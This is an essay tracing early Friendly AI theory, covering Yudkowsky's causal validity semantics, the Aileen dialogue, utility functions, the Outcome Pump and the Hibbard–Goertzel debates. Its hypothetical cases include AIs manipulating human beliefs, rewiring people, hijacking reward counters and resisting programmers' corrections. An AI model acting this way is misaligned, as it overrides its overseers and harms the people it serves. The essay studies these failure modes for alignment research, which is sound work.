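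People often can't give all their reasons for a judgment. An "anchor" is a judgment whose causes the AI does not fully know. For example, a programmer might say that an action is wrong, give an argument, and add that she may have left something out. If her argument is fallacious, the AI considers that there may be a valid reason she did not state, rather than simply discarding the judgment. It looks for that reason by questioning her or by reasoning from what it knows about humans.

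Yudkowsky warned programmers not to use anchors for emphasis. If they anchor everything that makes them nervous, the AI will learn mainly that they are nervous. If it then decides that their nervousness is unjustified, all those anchors will fail together.

He also argued that the AI would have no reason to alter people's brains to fit a shaper, because shapers are causes of its goals and not further goals. He conceded, however, that a badly designed AI might manipulate people's moral beliefs to make its supergoal easier to satisfy later, since the definition of Friendliness depends partly on what humans are like.

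Yudkowsky wanted the AI to arrive at a philosophy that did not depend on who its programmers were. He divided a human mind into three layers: the features nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and each person's own beliefs and memories. The AI would set aside the programmers' personal layer and combine the other two layers across humanity. He had no method for combining them, but he expected selfish desires mostly to cancel out, because each person favors somebody different, and altruistic desires to reinforce each other.

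### Causal validity semantics

Shapers let an AI correct its supergoals, but the programmers may also have made mistakes in the goal system itself, including the part that handles shapers. Causal validity semantics covers these mistakes by having the AI see its whole design as the result of a chain of causes, running from the programmers' intentions through their keystrokes to its code.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct errors in its own design as it would correct a typo. If it is typing "friendly" and a stray "q" appears after "fr", it deletes the "q" and continues with the word it meant to type, unless it has a reason to think "frqendly" is better. A programmer's typing error, a bug, a badly conceived goal system or a flipped bit in memory is likewise an outside cause that has disrupted somebody's plan. The AI should work out what the plan would have produced without the disruption, and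 rewrite itself to match. This rests on the principle that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes", so a goal that comes from a flipped bit is no more valid than the flipped bit.

In the third dialogue, the AI has causal validity semantics but still begins by making copies of its programmer. When he objects, it reasons that it should have the goals a sane version of him would want. It gives weight to his words because he is usually a good guide to those goals, and his later statements probably reflect better information. The AI therefore agrees to revise its goals, although it has already transformed the Midwest.

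For the final dialogue, Yudkowsky gave the AI better-integrated external reference semantics, some ethical injunctions and several "wisdom tournaments", exercises in handling problems that its design or knowledge does not fully equip it for. The AI still thinks it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it remembers having been wrong about its goals before, and reasons that losing ten seconds is much less bad than destroying the Midwest by mistake. It asks him, and he says no. It understands the original instruction no better than the earlier AIs did, but it avoids destroying the Midwest because it asks before acting.

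The problem is harder if the AI stops trusting its programmers altogether. If they overstate their confidence, it can discount their statements. But if it catches them deliberately lying about something fundamental, it must also suspect the methods they gave it for detecting lies.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI in this position must apply its suspicion to itself. Its goals and methods came from humans, so if human philosophy is fundamentally wrong, its own ideas about what to do instead are suspect too. It would need to explain where a better morality could come from. If no goals survived the examination, he hoped it would shut down in an orderly way, as its programmers had prepared it to do.

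The rule about valid causes is also hard to apply to the distant past. Yudkowsky supposed that there were no valid causes in the early universe, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. He replied that a rule that invalidates everything also invalidates itself, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on this part. He proposed "renormalization" rather than a final foundation, with the AI using its whole philosophy to judge each part of that philosophy and the history behind it. This test would probably catch an arbitrary goal slipped into a mostly sound philosophy, but it might miss an error shared by the principles used for judging.

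Goertzel doubted that anyone could yet predict whether such a system would be stable. In May 2002 he compared it to the weather and suggested that serious study would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who looked at a successful Friendly AI would see a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself, and that if they saw only a complicated system changing its own goals, the programmers had failed. His reply described success but not how to reach it. He also acknowledged that programmers can't use moral arguments to create a Friendly AI unless they already have one that listens to moral arguments.

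### The conversation with Aileen

In June 2002 Yudkowsky posted an imaginary conversation on SL4 to show what causal validity semantics should make possible. A programmer and an AI named Aileen discuss the dialogues about loving mommy and daddy. The programmer explains that a programmer's horror is evidence, but not proof, that he has built the AI wrongly, and that Aileen should not adopt the goal of minimizing horror. For example, selfish programmers might be horrified if their AI grew more intelligent, became altruistic and refused to make them kings of the world, but the AI would be right.

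Aileen asks how to tell the two situations apart. The programmer answers that the selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while the others would still think the AI mistaken. Aileen then asks what to do if greater intelligence makes every human selfish. He says, tentatively, that Aileen should still respect all living humans equally and also value people who do not yet exist. Aileen points out that this would contradict a conclusion that all the more intelligent humans share. He stands by his answer, so he is letting his own moral judgment overrule his test of what people would think if they were more intelligent.

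The programmer also advises Aileen to assume that the programmers are right in any such conflict until Aileen is far more intelligent than humans. If Aileen wrongly goes along with them, they can probably repair the damage later, but if it wrongly refuses, they probably can't. Aileen objects that the AIs in the dialogues went wrong by reasoning correctly from bad foundations, and that in their place its own foundations would override this advice. The programmer suggests remembering that any statement might be false, but Aileen replies that general doubt gives it no particular reason to side with him.

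His next argument succeeds in showing that Aileen loses little by going along with the programmers for a while, even when it thinks they are wrong. All of its reasoning about goals depends on what they intended, so if it can validly see now that they are wrong, it will probably still see this later.

Aileen also concludes that if the programmers try to win its agreement by contradicting what they taught it about recognizing mistakes, they are more likely to be wrong, and agreeing may do permanent damage. The programmer accepts this but tells Aileen to report any such conflict as a probable flaw in its design until it has had much more practice. The conclusion would protect Aileen from programmers who became dishonest, but it could also lead Aileen to resist honest programmers who had found an error in their earlier teaching.

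Yudkowsky warned against taking the conversation literally, because anyone who actually had it would be far behind in teaching the AI. But he tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable", because if he could imagine something going wrong with the AI, the AI should be able to recognize it as wrong. He had held this view for two years, since inventing causal validity semantics in 2000, and considered that a fairly good record for him. The claim covered only failures he could imagine, and it assumed the AI already understood what "wrong" meant.

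### Hibbard's criticism

The Institute also published a shorter set of guidelines based on the theory. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, from May 2003, Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions" without rigorous standards for what these meant. He looked for such standards in "Creating Friendly AI" and found none there. The programmers or the AI would have to supply the meanings, so a rich organization could choose ones that served its own interests.

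Hibbard also pointed out that an AI would need to be superintelligent to know most humans well enough to separate their shared features from their personal ones. Until then it would need other values to guide its learning, and the Institute had left those to the programmers as well.

Yudkowsky answered for the Institute the next day. He agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. To work, it would have to be stated entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations the AI knows how to perform. He was alarmed that he did not have the full specification, and said he was working on it. He worried less about organizations choosing selfish definitions than about people choosing definitions that did not do what they expected. He thought a young AI should not act in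 the outside world at all. If it had to, it should do what the programmers said, perhaps with a veto of its own.

Hibbard replied that the AI would have to meet large numbers of people to learn what they have in common, which is hard to do while keeping it out of the world. He also thought the Institute had put part of a theory of intelligence into its theory of safety. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent mind would model the events that produced it and judge them by its values, so the standards Yudkowsky needed could come only from those values. He wanted to specify the values directly, starting from human happiness. His argument exposes a gap in causal validity semantics, because an AI can trace every cause of its design and still not know which ones to count as errors. Two and a half years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the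 Institute's newer theory with no longer depending on these undefined terms.

Yudkowsky had worked out the arithmetic for a programmer's statement that X is unFriendly, and he thought programmers could add external reference semantics to any existing AI with explicitly stated goals. He gave no comparable calculation for identifying a shaper, finding the reason behind an anchor or deciding that a cause was invalid. When "Creating Friendly AI" appeared, the Institute had not begun to program its own AI. In April 2001 Yudkowsky had called his conclusion about causal validity "still very tentative", and expected to be able to rely on it more after a year or two, once people were building research versions. Two years later he still lacked the specification such a project would need. Long afterward, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* still listed getting an AI to cooperate with programmers who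 are improving its design as one of the challenges the Institute had to meet.

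## How the utility function replaced the goal hierarchy, 2002–2008

By the time Hibbard asked for rigorous definitions in 2003, Yudkowsky was already changing the terms he used to describe AI. Within a few years he was writing about utility functions over outcomes instead of supergoals. In a series of 2008 blog posts he looked back on this as an awakening, but he warned that he could not be sure of the order of events or even the years. His papers and emails from the period, which can be used to check these memories, also show that he had known about expected utility all along and that the larger change was in what he thought the formula described.

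### Supergoals and utility in 2002

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, used both vocabularies side by side. Most of the paper is about how an AI could build thoughts out of concepts and concepts out of sensory experience. In a short section on goals, he wrote that the description of the supergoal is "analogous to the intrinsic utility function". An event has intrinsic utility if it is valuable for itself, and its total utility also includes the value of what it leads to:

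total utility of e = u(e) + Σ P(f|e) u(f).

Here u is intrinsic utility, and the sum is over every later event f that e might cause, directly or indirectly. He added that desirability should behave exactly like the property of being predicted to lead to intrinsic utility. "Creating Friendly AI" had already described desirability this way, so in this respect the paper only supplied the standard name.

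His description of subgoals changed more. He now called them regularities in how actions lead to utility, since actions that cause a certain event mostly lead to something with intrinsic utility. These regularities form a "network (not hierarchical)", because the effects of an action can cross from one chain to another. For example, an action may cause a useful event but have side effects that block the later event that made the first one useful. Other features, such as a margin for error, help so many different plans that an AI can recognize them as good almost anywhere.

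The paper also explains how planning differs from prediction. If an AI will reach the same endpoint whether or not it takes an action, it can predict the endpoint with confidence, but the endpoint gives it no reason to take that action. Planning also often requires reasoning backward from a goal. A writer can choose every keystroke but cannot directly choose to write well, so she works back from good writing to correct spelling and fewer needless words, and then to individual keystrokes.

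Yudkowsky was willing to use a simple formula for goals, but he opposed looking for one that would explain intelligence. He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle would account for everything a mind does. He thought a mind needed many specialized parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body.

### Jaynes and probability as law

In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he had thought of probability theory as a tool that was useful in a surprising number of cases. He credited E. T. Jaynes's book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* with teaching him to see it as a law. On this view, a reasoner may have to depart from the rules to save computing power, but will still do less well than the rules allow. Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods and get the same answer each time. When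 other authors had reached a different answer, he found the step where they went wrong.

The people Yudkowsky asked about making AI safe often invented a plan on the spot, and no two of their plans agreed. He could see why many of these plans would fail, and realized that he too had trusted his own plans because he could not imagine how they would fail. He decided to keep only ideas he understood well enough to see that no other approach would work. None of his old theories met this standard, so he discarded them and began studying probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend both to minds that modify themselves.

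Yudkowsky could not remember whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognized his earlier mistakes. The record doesn't settle the order, but it shows that he held part of the new view by September 2002. In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he told the SL4 list that natural selection and human thought are both imperfect approximations of Bayes' rule, and that each works only insofar as it approximates the rule. Earlier organisms' success shapes later populations, much as a reasoner's observations shape her expectations. Yudkowsky was treating the rule as a law, since he applied it even to a process that nobody designed and that does no reasoning.

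In the 2001 theory, the AI was already supposed to regard a formula for expected value as the ideal and its own goal system as an approximation. The 2002 message extended this idea from one kind of machine to everything that succeeds other than by accident. Yudkowsky could hold this view and still reject the search for a single principle of design, because different designs can approximate the same ideal, just as different kinds of engine all obey the laws of thermodynamics.

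### The idea of an optimization process

Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) identifies the turning point as the moment he first understood the general idea of an optimization process. While writing the 2002 paper, he had contrasted natural selection, which is blind and has to play everything out in reality, with intelligence, which can look ahead and test ideas in imagination. After he put a draft online, a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that he had modeled his AI too closely on the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that humans probably could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it well enough. He later dismissed this reply as an excuse. He compared it to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers, when someone who understands flight can build one in many shapes.

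He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that restricted what could happen, although it neither thought nor evolved. If the effect required event C, it also required B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. He looked for what this effect had in common with human intelligence and natural selection, and his answer was "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

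This definition leaves out thoughts and desires. Almost any rearrangement of a car's parts would be unable to travel, so a working car is evidence that some process selected that arrangement, however the process worked internally. Even the thermostat, which Yudkowsky used in 2001 as an example of a system without goals, fits the definition to a small degree.

Judging by the dated texts, the idea of an optimization process appeared between late 2002 and early 2004. In September 2002, Yudkowsky had already put human thought and natural selection in one class, but he defined the class by Bayes' rule and mentioned no third case like the one in his story. In January 2004, Perry Metzger, another member of SL4, quoted and disputed a passage that called intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process". Yudkowsky probably wrote the passage, because its remark about natural selection using up variation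 closely matches one in the 2002 paper. In May, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

He complained that he had missed the flaw in his 1997 design "for six damned years", which also suggests 2003. A commenter under the 2008 post thought that most of this had happened about a year earlier, but the same commenter also dated "Creating Friendly AI" too early, to late 2000 or early 2001. It came out in June 2001.

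The flaw was in the design in which the AI was to discover its own goals. Yudkowsky now concluded that, to the extent the design was coherent, the AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. These help with almost any goal, but the design gave the AI no final goal to use them for.

Yudkowsky also recalled that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI as a precaution, though he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could really turn its surroundings into paperclips. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he wrote that only the insight into optimization made him realize that nature was allowed to kill him. He had been describing such disasters since 1998, but he later became more confident that a machine could work this way and that his own design would have done so.

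### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky used a version of the story's device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). His version, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin lands heads. The pump has no mind and cannot understand English.

Its user can also set a "future function", which gives each outcome its own probability of causing a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 percent of the time and tails 1 percent of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times in 100. In general, let p(o) be the probability of outcome o without the pump, and r(o) the probability that o causes a reset. Time keeps resetting until some outcome survives, so the final probability of o is

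p(o) (1 − r(o)) / Σ p(x) (1 − r(x)),

where the sum covers every possible outcome x. Someone who wants a mysterious machine to pay out as much money as possible could set a reset probability of 99.999999 percent for $10 and 99.99999 percent for $100. The larger payment then survives ten times as often as the smaller one. The user can favor high payments in this way without knowing how high they can go.

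In the post, a person in a wheelchair uses an Outcome Pump to try to save their mother, who is trapped in a burning building. The user identifies her to the pump with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets farther from the building's center. The gas main then explodes and throws her body clear of the building. The pump has worked correctly, but the user did not include her survival in the function.

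Whether the pump would produce the explosion depends on the probabilities. If, without the pump, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her out and an explosion has a 1 in a million chance of throwing her farther, the rescue starts out 100,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. With a gentle future function, the pump would therefore usually produce the rescue. As the differences between reset probabilities become more extreme, the pump behaves more like an agent that maximizes a utility function.

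*Value is complex and fragile* quotes the post's conclusion. The pump's user cannot predict which of her values she will need to judge how it reaches an outcome, just as a programmer cannot write down a chess move for every possible position. Only a device that shares all her standards of judgment would be safe.

The Outcome Pump also shows why Yudkowsky came to think the word "goal" had misled him. He called a goal "a mentalistic object". People who hear that a machine has goals tend to imagine a creature that wants something. They then naturally ask whether some of its goals are wiser than others, whether it will decide to change them, or whether it will realize that they are not what its programmers meant. These questions make little sense for the pump, which has a set of reset probabilities and cannot reconsider them.

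This criticism affects Yudkowsky's own earlier work. External reference semantics was a proposal for an AI that realizes its goals are not what its programmers meant. Unlike the pump, however, an AI can have a model of its programmers, and its designers can make its choices depend on what that model implies about the programmers' intentions. The comparison shows only that the designers have to build in this dependence, since an AI will not reconsider its aims merely because people call them goals.

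### AIXI and the provable invariant

Marcus Hutter, a researcher at a Swiss AI institute, supplied the kind of compact formula for intelligence that Yudkowsky had opposed in 2002. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2007) equated goal-driven behavior with maximizing some utility function and defined an ideal agent called AIXI. The manuscript dates from January 2003 and appeared in the same book as Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. As *The Problem with AIXI* explains, AIXI initially gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, using a method developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It then raises the probability of hypotheses that fit its observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI exactly, because its calculations would never finish on a real computer.

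Yudkowsky valued AIXI as a test for other people's ideas because it is completely defined, so nobody can answer a criticism by promising another feature, as the designer of an unfinished system can. In 2003 he challenged Goertzel to work out what would happen if he applied his approach to machine morality to AIXI. Goertzel replied that missing a danger in AIXI after a few spare moments of thought would prove little about his own system, which he understood far better.

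In the May 2004 paper, Yudkowsky divided the work of Friendly AI into three problems. One was to keep an "abstract invariant", something that stays the same however much the AI changes itself. He thought this was relatively straightforward in theory. He considered it harder to choose something nice for the AI to do, and hardest to find a framework for invariants that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI could perfectly preserve the aim of maximizing a reward signal and fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of the reward total.

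Five months later, in a discussion of the Gödel machine, Yudkowsky no longer made the first problem sound straightforward. The Gödel machine is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change increases expected utility. Wei Dai, a member of SL4, thought its programmers could build the utility function into the axioms it uses to construct proofs. Yudkowsky answered that he could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same result as a full calculation, as when a chess program skips lines of play that cannot affect its choice. But proving that a shortcut will probably help, though it sometimes fails, seemed to him a whole new class of problem. Dai also pointed out that programmers might define the utility function carelessly, and said he did not see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky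 replied, "That's the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell, isn't it?"

In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) formally defined "Friendliness" as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". Such an optimizer uses each improvement to help it make the next. The AI would check its own code against the invariant. This calculation would allow for some probability of chip error, and a single flipped bit must not be enough to destroy the system.

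He acknowledged that a proof of this kind could be useless. Suppose programmers prove that a self-improving version of AIXI will always maximize its "reward channel", by which they mean a button they press when they are pleased. The AI might make the term refer to a counter inside itself, which would still match the formal definition. The theorem would be true, but the programmers would have proved the wrong thing. Even if AIXI worked exactly as Hutter specified, it would rearrange everything it could reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

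Yudkowsky listed four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving optimizer can provably obey.
2. Given an invariant, design an optimizer that proves it will follow that invariant.
3. Devise a way of translating a human intention into an invariant, and of checking the translation.
4. Intend something good.

Translating and checking an intention preserves much of causal validity semantics. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the entire process that created it, including its programmers' fallible reasoning, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He hoped for perhaps 90 percent confidence in this part, and said he was still trying to figure out how to do it. His 2001 aim therefore survived in the new framework, but as an unsolved problem.

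Yudkowsky did not insist that a Friendly AI must have a fixed utility function. In June 2004 he wrote that humans are not expected-utility maximizers, so programmers cannot simply copy a utility function from people to a machine. He pointed out that the original mathematics derives what an agent wants from its decisions. An AI that carried out his volition proposal would accordingly approximate what humanity would decide under certain idealized conditions. In his October exchange with Dai he again set aside the assumption that a Friendly AI must use a utility function. He was thus using utility functions to describe powerful AI in general before he was ready to say that the AI he hoped to build would have one.

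### The formal sketch of 2007

By June 2006 Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, in which he used "AI" to refer to a vast range of possible optimization processes. When Hibbard objected to the draft's criticism of him, Yudkowsky replied that many researchers had made similar mistakes but Hibbard had published his. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky restated the distinction between supergoals and subgoals for readers of Overcoming Bias.

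He began in ordinary language, where a terminal value seems to be something a person wants regardless of its consequences. It seems he would want to save his sister's life whatever happened afterward, but would want to give her penicillin only because it might save her. Yet he would not save her if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and it would be strange to conclude from this that he values her life only because he expects no black hole.

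He therefore turned to the idea of types in computer programming. A type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text, and a strict programming language will not accept one type where it needs another. His decision system has four elements:

| Element | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A list of possible outcomes | The sister lives; the sister dies |
| Actions | A list of possible actions | Give penicillin; don't give penicillin |
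| Utility function | A number for each outcome | A higher number if she lives |
| Conditional probabilities | The probability of each outcome, given each action | Her chance of living with and without the drug |

The system gives the patient the drug if doing so has higher expected utility than withholding it. It would withhold the drug if it learned that she was allergic and more likely to die with it than without it.

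The utility function in this system applies only to outcomes. Giving penicillin is an action, so it has no utility of its own, only an expected utility that the system recalculates each time. The black hole is not a problem if each outcome describes what happens to both the sister and the Earth. The utility function can then give her life real weight and still assign a very low utility to the outcome in which she lives but the Earth is destroyed.

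The 2007 system uses the same calculation as "Creating Friendly AI", which also had no separate list of subgoals. In 2001, Yudkowsky had to warn programmers against turning a means into an end, but in the 2007 system, treating penicillin as an end would break the rules about types.

The sketch can be this tidy because it ignores how much computation planning takes. A plan with ten steps and ten choices at each step has ten billion possible versions, and the sketch would treat each as a separate action. A real planner would therefore need cached subgoals again, which could go out of date as before.

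### What the new description could explain

With the new vocabulary, Yudkowsky could calculate a machine's choice from its options, probabilities and utilities, without first deciding whether it thinks or wants anything. Anyone who expected the machine to outgrow a bad aim had to identify the part of the machine that would replace that aim. In principle, people could have asked for the same explanation with a goal hierarchy, but words such as "mistaken" and "intention" made it easy to imagine a sensible person inside the AI who would know what they meant. Hibbard had complained about these same words in 2003.

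A commenter named Roko made the best case against the new description in the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Roko agreed that people should think of minds as physical systems, but denied that every mind maximizes a utility function. Roko warned that people had found a simple formalism and might build the agent it describes even if human values did not fit it. As a counterexample, Roko described a program that alternates between state A and state B forever, which no preference for one state over the other can explain.

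Another commenter, Shane, replied that the program maximizes a function that gives 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to any other history. Roko answered that if utilities can attach to whole histories, then every agent trivially maximizes some function. Carl, another commenter, defended the use of histories, arguing that pleasure, for example, cannot exist in a single instant. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility and said that some aims, such as preserving people's self-determination, were hard to describe in these terms, but he stood by his insight.

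Roko was right that saying an agent maximizes some function of the whole history of the world tells us nothing about the agent. The description becomes informative when the function is much simpler than the behavior it predicts. In the burning building example, a single rule about distance explains the explosion and many other things the pump might do, whereas Shane's function only restates what the program does. Roko also saw no evidence for Omohundro's claim, made earlier that year, that minds tend to become utility maximizers as they modify themselves.

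## The third view: motives learned or spread across many constraints

Like Roko, Bill Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore doubted that a simple formula could hold a machine's values. They expected a machine to learn its motives from experience, or to have motives that came from many parts of its mind working together. They did not want a single goal at the top of a hierarchy or a utility function that programmers write in advance.

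### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, which is why societies need judges. He pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed reinforcement learning instead, in which a machine becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring a reward. The reward would come from human happiness.

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into more powerful machines, so that people's happiness strengthens whatever behavior led to it. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would value the happiness they predicted.

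Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness. If nine people score 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and one scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. Three years later, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* suggested continuing to count people after they die, at the lowest possible value, so that the death would lower the average to 7.2. Hibbard also gave extra weight to unhappiness and to the long term, so that a machine would not trade lasting happiness for brief pleasure.

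The 2004 paper also dropped the fixed detector, because AI might change the world so much that old ways of recognizing happiness would stop working. One set of processes would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognized agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness the first set detected.

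### The argument over smiling faces

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that an AI with Hibbard's values could satisfy them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard's best reply in the dispute was that a baby first loves its mother through simple values such as warmth, milk and smiles. As the baby learns about the world, these connect to a rich understanding of who she is. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet nothing he knew about the world suggested replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His example shows that a mind can start with simple rewards and come to care about the person behind them. But it does not identify what in the human brain causes this, so it gives little reason to expect the same from a machine with a different design.

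The dispute resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky's draft chapter on AI risk used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. He told a story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The US Army wanted it to detect camouflaged tanks, but it learned to detect cloudy days instead. Yudkowsky then asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

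Hibbard (2006) answered that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied that even a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same wrong lesson from the army's photographs. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, people's frowns will weigh little against the vast number of pictures it classes as smiles. He admitted that for years he too had judged how stupid an outcome was by how far it was from what he wanted.

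Hibbard objected that this showed a problem with one kind of algorithm. He said reinforcement learning is a type of problem that many algorithms can solve. His examples were evolution, in which survival reinforces mutations, and science, in which successful predictions reinforce theories. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it would produce an intelligence hostile to humans.

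Yudkowsky doubted that it was enough for intelligence, but said his argument was about friendliness. He distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way somebody wants. He illustrated this with two sets of examples that an AI might sort by either of two rules.

| Examples | Number | "Human smiles" | "Anything that looks like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: human smiles | 3 | Yes | Yes |
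| Training: dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12 | No | No |
| Later: human smiles | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Later: tiny smiley faces | 3 | No | Yes |
| Later: animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | 13 | No | No |

Both rules fit all 15 training examples. The AI can easily tell a smiley face from a human face, but nothing in the later examples shows which rule the programmers had in mind. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the 18 later examples into two groups, and the training examples alone rule out none of them. Any real learner favors some rules over others, usually simpler ones, and it could favor a different rule from the one its programmers used.

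Hibbard replied that people face this problem constantly and still understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI rewarded for agreeing with humans about how to classify things would learn to classify them as humans do, and humans agree that a smiley face is not a person. Yudkowsky had already objected in the same exchange that an AI seeking agreement also has to classify what counts as agreement, so it might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

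In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face. The contradiction disappears if the AI can tell them apart and gets a reward from both. Hibbard was right that the failure of one network does not prove that every algorithm will fail, but because he left the choice of algorithm open, he could not show that any would succeed.

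Someone else in the June discussion objected that even with accurate recognition, the AI could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard pointed to psychological research that separates pleasure from eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well. This distinction better describes what the AI should value, but it doesn't explain how the AI would learn to value it.

### Hibbard's later use of utility functions

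In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different flaw in his proposal, that the AI would increase its reward by changing humans so that they were easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong but now called it moot. This failure resembles the AI's offer to rewire its programmer in Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogues. It is harder to prevent than the smiley-face failure because the AI need not misclassify anything. Human consensus would not prevent it either, because the AI could alter the people who form that consensus.

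By the time he wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) had come to favor utility functions. He listed the renamed Singularity Institute as an affiliation alongside his university. He argued that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes, and can settle cases where rules conflict. To keep the AI from altering people for its own convenience, he used a function that judges the world at one time by the values of humans at another. Suppose an AI made everybody content to sit still, and people today would hate that future. A function that used today's values would give it a low score, even though the people living in it would approve.

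Hibbard still thought that machines should learn human values, and argued that people cannot describe those values adequately in rules. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, that its writers were too pessimistic about machines learning values. People learn what others value through long, close contact, and he thought more intelligent machines could too. He also remained concerned about who would control such machines. In 2003 he had warned that rich organizations could exploit the undefined terms in the Institute's guidelines, and in the book he wanted developers to be open about their work and to represent everyone's interests.

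### Goertzel's doubts about a single top goal

In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) explained that the goals of Novamente, the AI he was designing, did not naturally form a hierarchy. Its designers could imitate Yudkowsky's arrangement by constantly activating a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to link its other goals to it. Goertzel doubted that this arrangement would last once the system began rewriting itself.

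If the AI makes a small error during one rewrite and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will plan the next rewrite with this poorer judgment, and the errors may build up. If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of damaging the AI's concept of Friendliness and no later version repairs it, the chance that the concept survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Yudkowsky designed causal validity semantics to make later versions repair such damage, but they can do so only while they still recognize it as damage.

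Goertzel also considered giving the AI a second goal, to keep its concept of Friendliness from changing. He thought this would be extremely difficult because every concept gets its meaning from its connections to others. An AI could leave the part labeled "Friendliness" untouched and still change what it means by changing the concepts connected to it. He tentatively suggested regular contact with friendly humans, since people who frequently deal with one another tend to keep the same definitions.

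Two months later, in "Thoughts on AI Morality", Goertzel (2002) also argued that minds naturally place abstract concepts above concrete ones. Being good to humans is a fairly concrete value, so he called a system with this value at the top "intrinsically unworkable" and expected self-modification to rearrange it. He preferred to start with values that programmers can define mathematically, such as creating new patterns and preserving useful old ones. Teachers would add the value of life and happiness later by giving the AI pleasure in the presence of living beings and happy people. He stressed that all this was speculation.

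He and his colleagues had found in practice that they needed to give their early prototypes the goal of staying healthy. A young system has to avoid using up its memory long before it can work out why running out would be bad for anyone. Under the 2001 theory, programmers could tell the AI that staying healthy serves Friendliness, but only if it was already advanced enough to understand them.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that Goertzel had confused how concepts are related with how events lead to one another. "Animal" is a more abstract concept than "dog", but nobody feeds a dog as a means to feeding an animal. Yudkowsky thought that goals mostly involve concepts of medium generality, which people can easily picture. This answers Goertzel's argument about abstraction well, but his argument about accumulating errors does not depend on that one.

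Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, proposed three principles: happiness, growth and choice. An AI that valued only happiness might favor a universe containing only an endless wave of pleasure. Adding growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, would prevent this, but an AI that valued only happiness and growth might replace humans with happier and more productive minds. Goertzel added choice so that the wishes of existing people would count, though they would not always prevail. He considered the survival of the three principles more important than that of the human race.

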